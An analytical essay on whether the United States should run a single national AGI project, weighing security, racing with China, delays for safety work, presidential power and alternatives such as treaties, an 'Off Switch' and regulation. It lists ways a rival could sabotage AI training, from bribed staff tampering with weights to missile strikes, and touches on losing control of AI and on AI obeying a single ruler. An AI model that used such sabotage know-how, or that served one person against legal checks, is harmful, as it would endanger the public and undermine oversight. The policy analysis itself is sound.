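A single national project could slow American AI development when safety required it, which competing companies can't easily do. But it would also give whoever is president control of an extremely powerful technology, and it might provoke China into racing or even attacking. A law that made every company wait at the same time could provide much of the same safety with less danger. Whether a project would be worth it depends mainly on how far ahead the United States is, how hard advanced AI is to control, and how much one trusts the presidency.

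### Aschenbrenner's case

If superintelligence turns out to be as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, the chief executive of a private company that builds it will command that power. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that only a government has a lawful chain of command for something so powerful. Americans rely on elections, courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders to keep the state's nuclear weapons in check, not on several companies owning some too. The AI companies' own arrangements have a poorer record. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back in charge within five days. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm a national project's main officials. He also wants Congress to know about the project, whereas even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project.

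He thinks security alone would justify a national project. Once China has stolen a company's model weights, the company's safety precautions no longer matter much, because China will run the copy under its own. He thinks a private company probably couldn't prevent such a theft by itself.

A national project could also use some of its lead to work on safety. A company that stops to check a worrying model falls behind its American rivals, at least one of which may be less careful. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might solve this problem if AI improved slowly. But he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to act on ambiguous test results, which he compares to fighting a war. He claims only that start-ups would handle this worse than a government would.

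Finally, a government can bargain with other governments. Aschenbrenner wants close allies to pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects. The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging, because Congress cut Britain off from American atomic secrets in 1946 and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

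The security argument for a single project is weaker than it looks, because the government could protect several companies or require all of them to meet a high security standard, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). One project would still have an advantage, since a spy who can choose between four similar models will target the worst-guarded one. But China would also try harder to steal from a project that held everything.

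### The case from the left

Some people support public ownership for reasons other than competition with China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that a few rich men shouldn't control a technology that could take away people's jobs, their freedom and perhaps their lives. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something deadly or exaggerating to raise their share price. Ackerman notes that the work continues even though Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

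He also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he has a point that Anthropic helped choose the number.

In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says that the owners should get nothing for their companies, and calls the matter "a sovereignty question". He suggests using the Defense Production Act to take them. But the act no longer lets presidents requisition property, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder measure, a 50 per cent public stake in the large AI companies.

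The argument from accountability avoids some of the objections to Aschenbrenner's project, because a publicly owned company wouldn't have to race. It could sell its existing models and leave the riskiest research alone. But the new owner would in practice be the executive branch, which in 2026 meant Donald Trump's administration. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Trump's supporters of hypocrisy because of his interest in public stakes. Ackerman's best answer is that voters can replace a president but not a chief executive. That answer depends on elections, which a government with superintelligence might be able to manipulate.

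### Would China sabotage it?

A project that aimed at lasting American dominance would frighten China before it had built anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that Beijing couldn't accept either result. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept control, China would be at their mercy. So it would try to stop the project, starting with the quietest methods:

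1. Spies find out how the project works and where it is vulnerable.
2. Bribed or blackmailed staff tamper with the weights or the training data, while hackers quietly spoil the training.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centres' cooling or the power plants nearby.
4. Missiles hit the data centres themselves.
5. China threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Training runs often go wrong, so covert sabotage could look like an ordinary fault. The government could build the data centres underground, but that would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and China could interfere during construction.

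Hendrycks and colleagues think this vulnerability could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If each side expects the other to sabotage any rush for superintelligence, neither has much reason to try. Both governments would explain in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They would also build data centres far from cities, let the other side see some of what happened inside, and agree not to fortify them. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences for a similar reason. Schmidt's support for this is a little surprising, because the think tank he founded had recommended several AGI programmes two months earlier.

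The threat may not be believable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough. It is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres over computing that looks harmless, but they don't rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

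Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with good security. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that a project's defences would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to look inside and do damage. RAND's top security level is meant to stop such states, so a government that reached it would protect its models from theft but also make the rival's threat of sabotage less credible.

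Supporters of a project can also reply that China fears the AI largely regardless of who owns it. China would have the same reason to sabotage a private company close to superintelligence, and the company would be less able to defend itself. The objection is therefore strongest against a project that announces a race, as the one recommended to Congress in 2024 would have done.

### Racing towards something nobody can control

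Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also suggest that racing is dangerous. People who want to race believe that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve too fast for any other country to catch up or respond. Such rapid improvement would also leave people the least time to learn how to control it.

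A race would be dangerous even before that point. China would leave an American project alone only in three situations:

- It didn't understand what was at stake, in which case there would be no race to win.
- It didn't know how far the Americans had got, which is unlikely when the work needs enormous data centres.
- It expected to win, in which case the Americans would have no spare time for safety.

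Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times as large.

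The United States and China may be in what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In this table, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

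(The original prints the two mixed results the other way round. That must be a slip, because it would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did.)

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so the United States would need only a little trust in China to choose it.

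The numbers are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. Suppose instead that being the only country with a superintelligence was worth 15 if the country kept control of it and nothing if it lost control. Racing alone would then be worth 13.5 with a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, which is more than the 10 for mutual restraint, but only 7.5 with a 50 per cent chance. Two officials who disagreed only about how hard AI is to control could therefore reasonably want opposite policies.

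Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic about checking that the other side is holding back. They say a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. But in 2026, the models that companies sold to the public were also speeding up AI research, often in the same kind of data centre, so an inspector might struggle to tell such a project from civilian work. Their argument also applies only to a race. The government could run a project for security or public control without trying to build superintelligence first, although China would have to believe that it wasn't racing.

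### Who could afford a three-month delay?

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and is about to train a model that could take over AI research. Some test results look worrying, and the safety researchers ask for three months to investigate. A single national project can agree to this and still be nine months ahead.

Now suppose that four American companies are competing, and that the other three are one, two and four months behind the leader. If only the leader waits, it drops to third place. The second company trains a similar model a month after the leader would have, perhaps without noticing the problem. The leader can foresee this, so it probably won't wait.

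| | Who waits | Does the safety work come first? | Lead over China afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The project | Yes | 9 months |
| Four companies, no common rule | The leader alone | No, because the second company goes ahead | 11 months |
| Four companies, one rule for all | All four | Yes | 9 months |

Four companies under a common rule do as well as one project, and even the slowest is five months ahead of China. But someone must be able to make every company stop. A national project has that power automatically, and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed would give it to the government by law. A single project would be easier to supervise, since inspectors wouldn't have to check whether four companies were secretly continuing. But Forethought points out that competing companies also examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible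 than their rivals, and a merger would end that.

A twelve-month lead is a generous assumption, though, since estimates in 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to seven months. A three-month delay would use up half of a six-month lead and all of a three-month one. If China had already stolen the weights, neither a national project nor a private company would have any lead.

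A merger might lengthen the lead, because pooling the companies' chips could bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. Hadshar and Davidson doubt the gain would last. China might merge its own companies in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American project would also probably be slower and more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced. A president who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause, however large the lead.

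### The power it would give a president

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that one project would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies understand the technology and have a reason to expose wrongdoing at a rival. If someone secretly trained a model to obey one person, a competitor might notice. A single project would have no competitor to do this, and it would work more closely with the White House than four companies could. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI.

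Aschenbrenner replies that private development concentrates power too, and in people nobody elected. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government. He adds in a footnote that the executive wouldn't need the employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work by then.

The footnote also undermines his case. American safeguards against a president who breaks the law depend partly on people who can refuse to help, such as soldiers, prosecutors and civil servants. If AI did their work and obeyed whoever was in charge, a president wouldn't need them either. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. Building such an AI is a technical problem as well as a legal one, and a secret race would make it harder to solve.

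Good design could reduce the danger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that only trains and tests the basic models, then gives many private companies access to versions nearly as good as its best. They admit that these limits would be set by policy, and ask what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. Such a policy would be easier to cancel than competition between private developers.

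The government's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence on how far to trust the executive branch, but the courts disagreed about whether officials had punished the company for its views. Anyone who thinks the officials did so has good reason to fear a national project under their control. The project would also outlast those officials, so people who would welcome it under one president might not welcome it under the next.

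This objection counts for less the greater the risk from AI itself. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a good deal of presidential power in return for a real chance to slow down, because who is in charge of an AI matters little if nobody can control it.

### Would officials slow or politicise the research?

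Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 that government control would destroy the competition that had made American AI successful. In a market, many firms try different ideas and most fail, but under government control officials would decide which ideas get support, and companies would learn to please them instead of customers. Thierer's main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to help reform the board, concluded that it served the airlines so well that the only solution was to abolish it.

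Thierer also cites a more recent case, in which the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers about politics.

Supporters of a national project can answer that the government built the atomic bomb and reached the moon quickly. But it was clear when those projects had succeeded, while people disagree about what would count as AGI. Supporters can also argue that a dangerous technology needs slower research, but that argument holds only if China moves slowly too.

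The warning about politics is harder to answer because AI, unlike a bomb, can write people's letters and explain the news to them. The warning applies most strongly to a project that also runs the public's chatbots, and much less to one that leaves chatbots to private companies.

### An agreement with China or an enforced halt

Some critics would rather remove the reason to race. An agreement with China to slow down, which is Marsh's Plan A, would let both countries work on safety without either falling behind. Rendall and colleagues think the chances of an agreement are better than most Americans assume, because it isn't clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and they add that talk of a race could push it into one. But China's public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government planning a secret programme would try to look relaxed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel,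 Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools to monitor advanced chips and stop dangerous work on them. Governments would later use it to halt the most advanced AI until researchers could justify carrying on, which might take decades. The two researchers rate four possible courses:

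| | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the institute's judgements, and it already regards losing control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Even so, a national project does better than light regulation only on misuse, and does worse in two other columns. The low risk of war under a halt looks doubtful because it assumes that the major powers agree. Forcing a halt on one that refused could itself start a war.

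A purely voluntary pause would be even weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues note that armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. Monitoring chips would help for a time, but Rendall and colleagues expect better methods eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A halt that needs to last thirty years will fail if that happens within ten.

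Countries could also build AGI together. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to succeed in a very fast take-off could decide what happens next for the whole world, which gives other countries a strong reason to want a vote. Researchers at Forethought have discussed a coalition led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964. It would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, like a telephone network, rather than as a weapon. Allies might accept this more readily than a purely American project, but China would still have a reason to race if it were left out.

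### Private development under law

Thierer would keep AI private and deal with its harms through taxes and rules that apply to every industry. He opposes licensing and long reviews because he fears regulatory capture. But general rules wouldn't let anyone order four companies to wait three months, so they wouldn't solve the problem that makes a national project attractive.

Hadshar and Davidson describe stricter rules that might make private development safer. The government could require a central body to approve the training of any much more capable model. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, it could also make that company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. Each sale would give spies another copy to steal, so every buyer would need very good security.

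Barnett and Scher doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to their militaries. This doubt applies less to private development under strict rules, which would already give officials much of what they would otherwise seize. Congress had passed no such rules by December 2026. The companies were still competing under voluntary promises, and of these critics only Thierer comes close to defending that arrangement.
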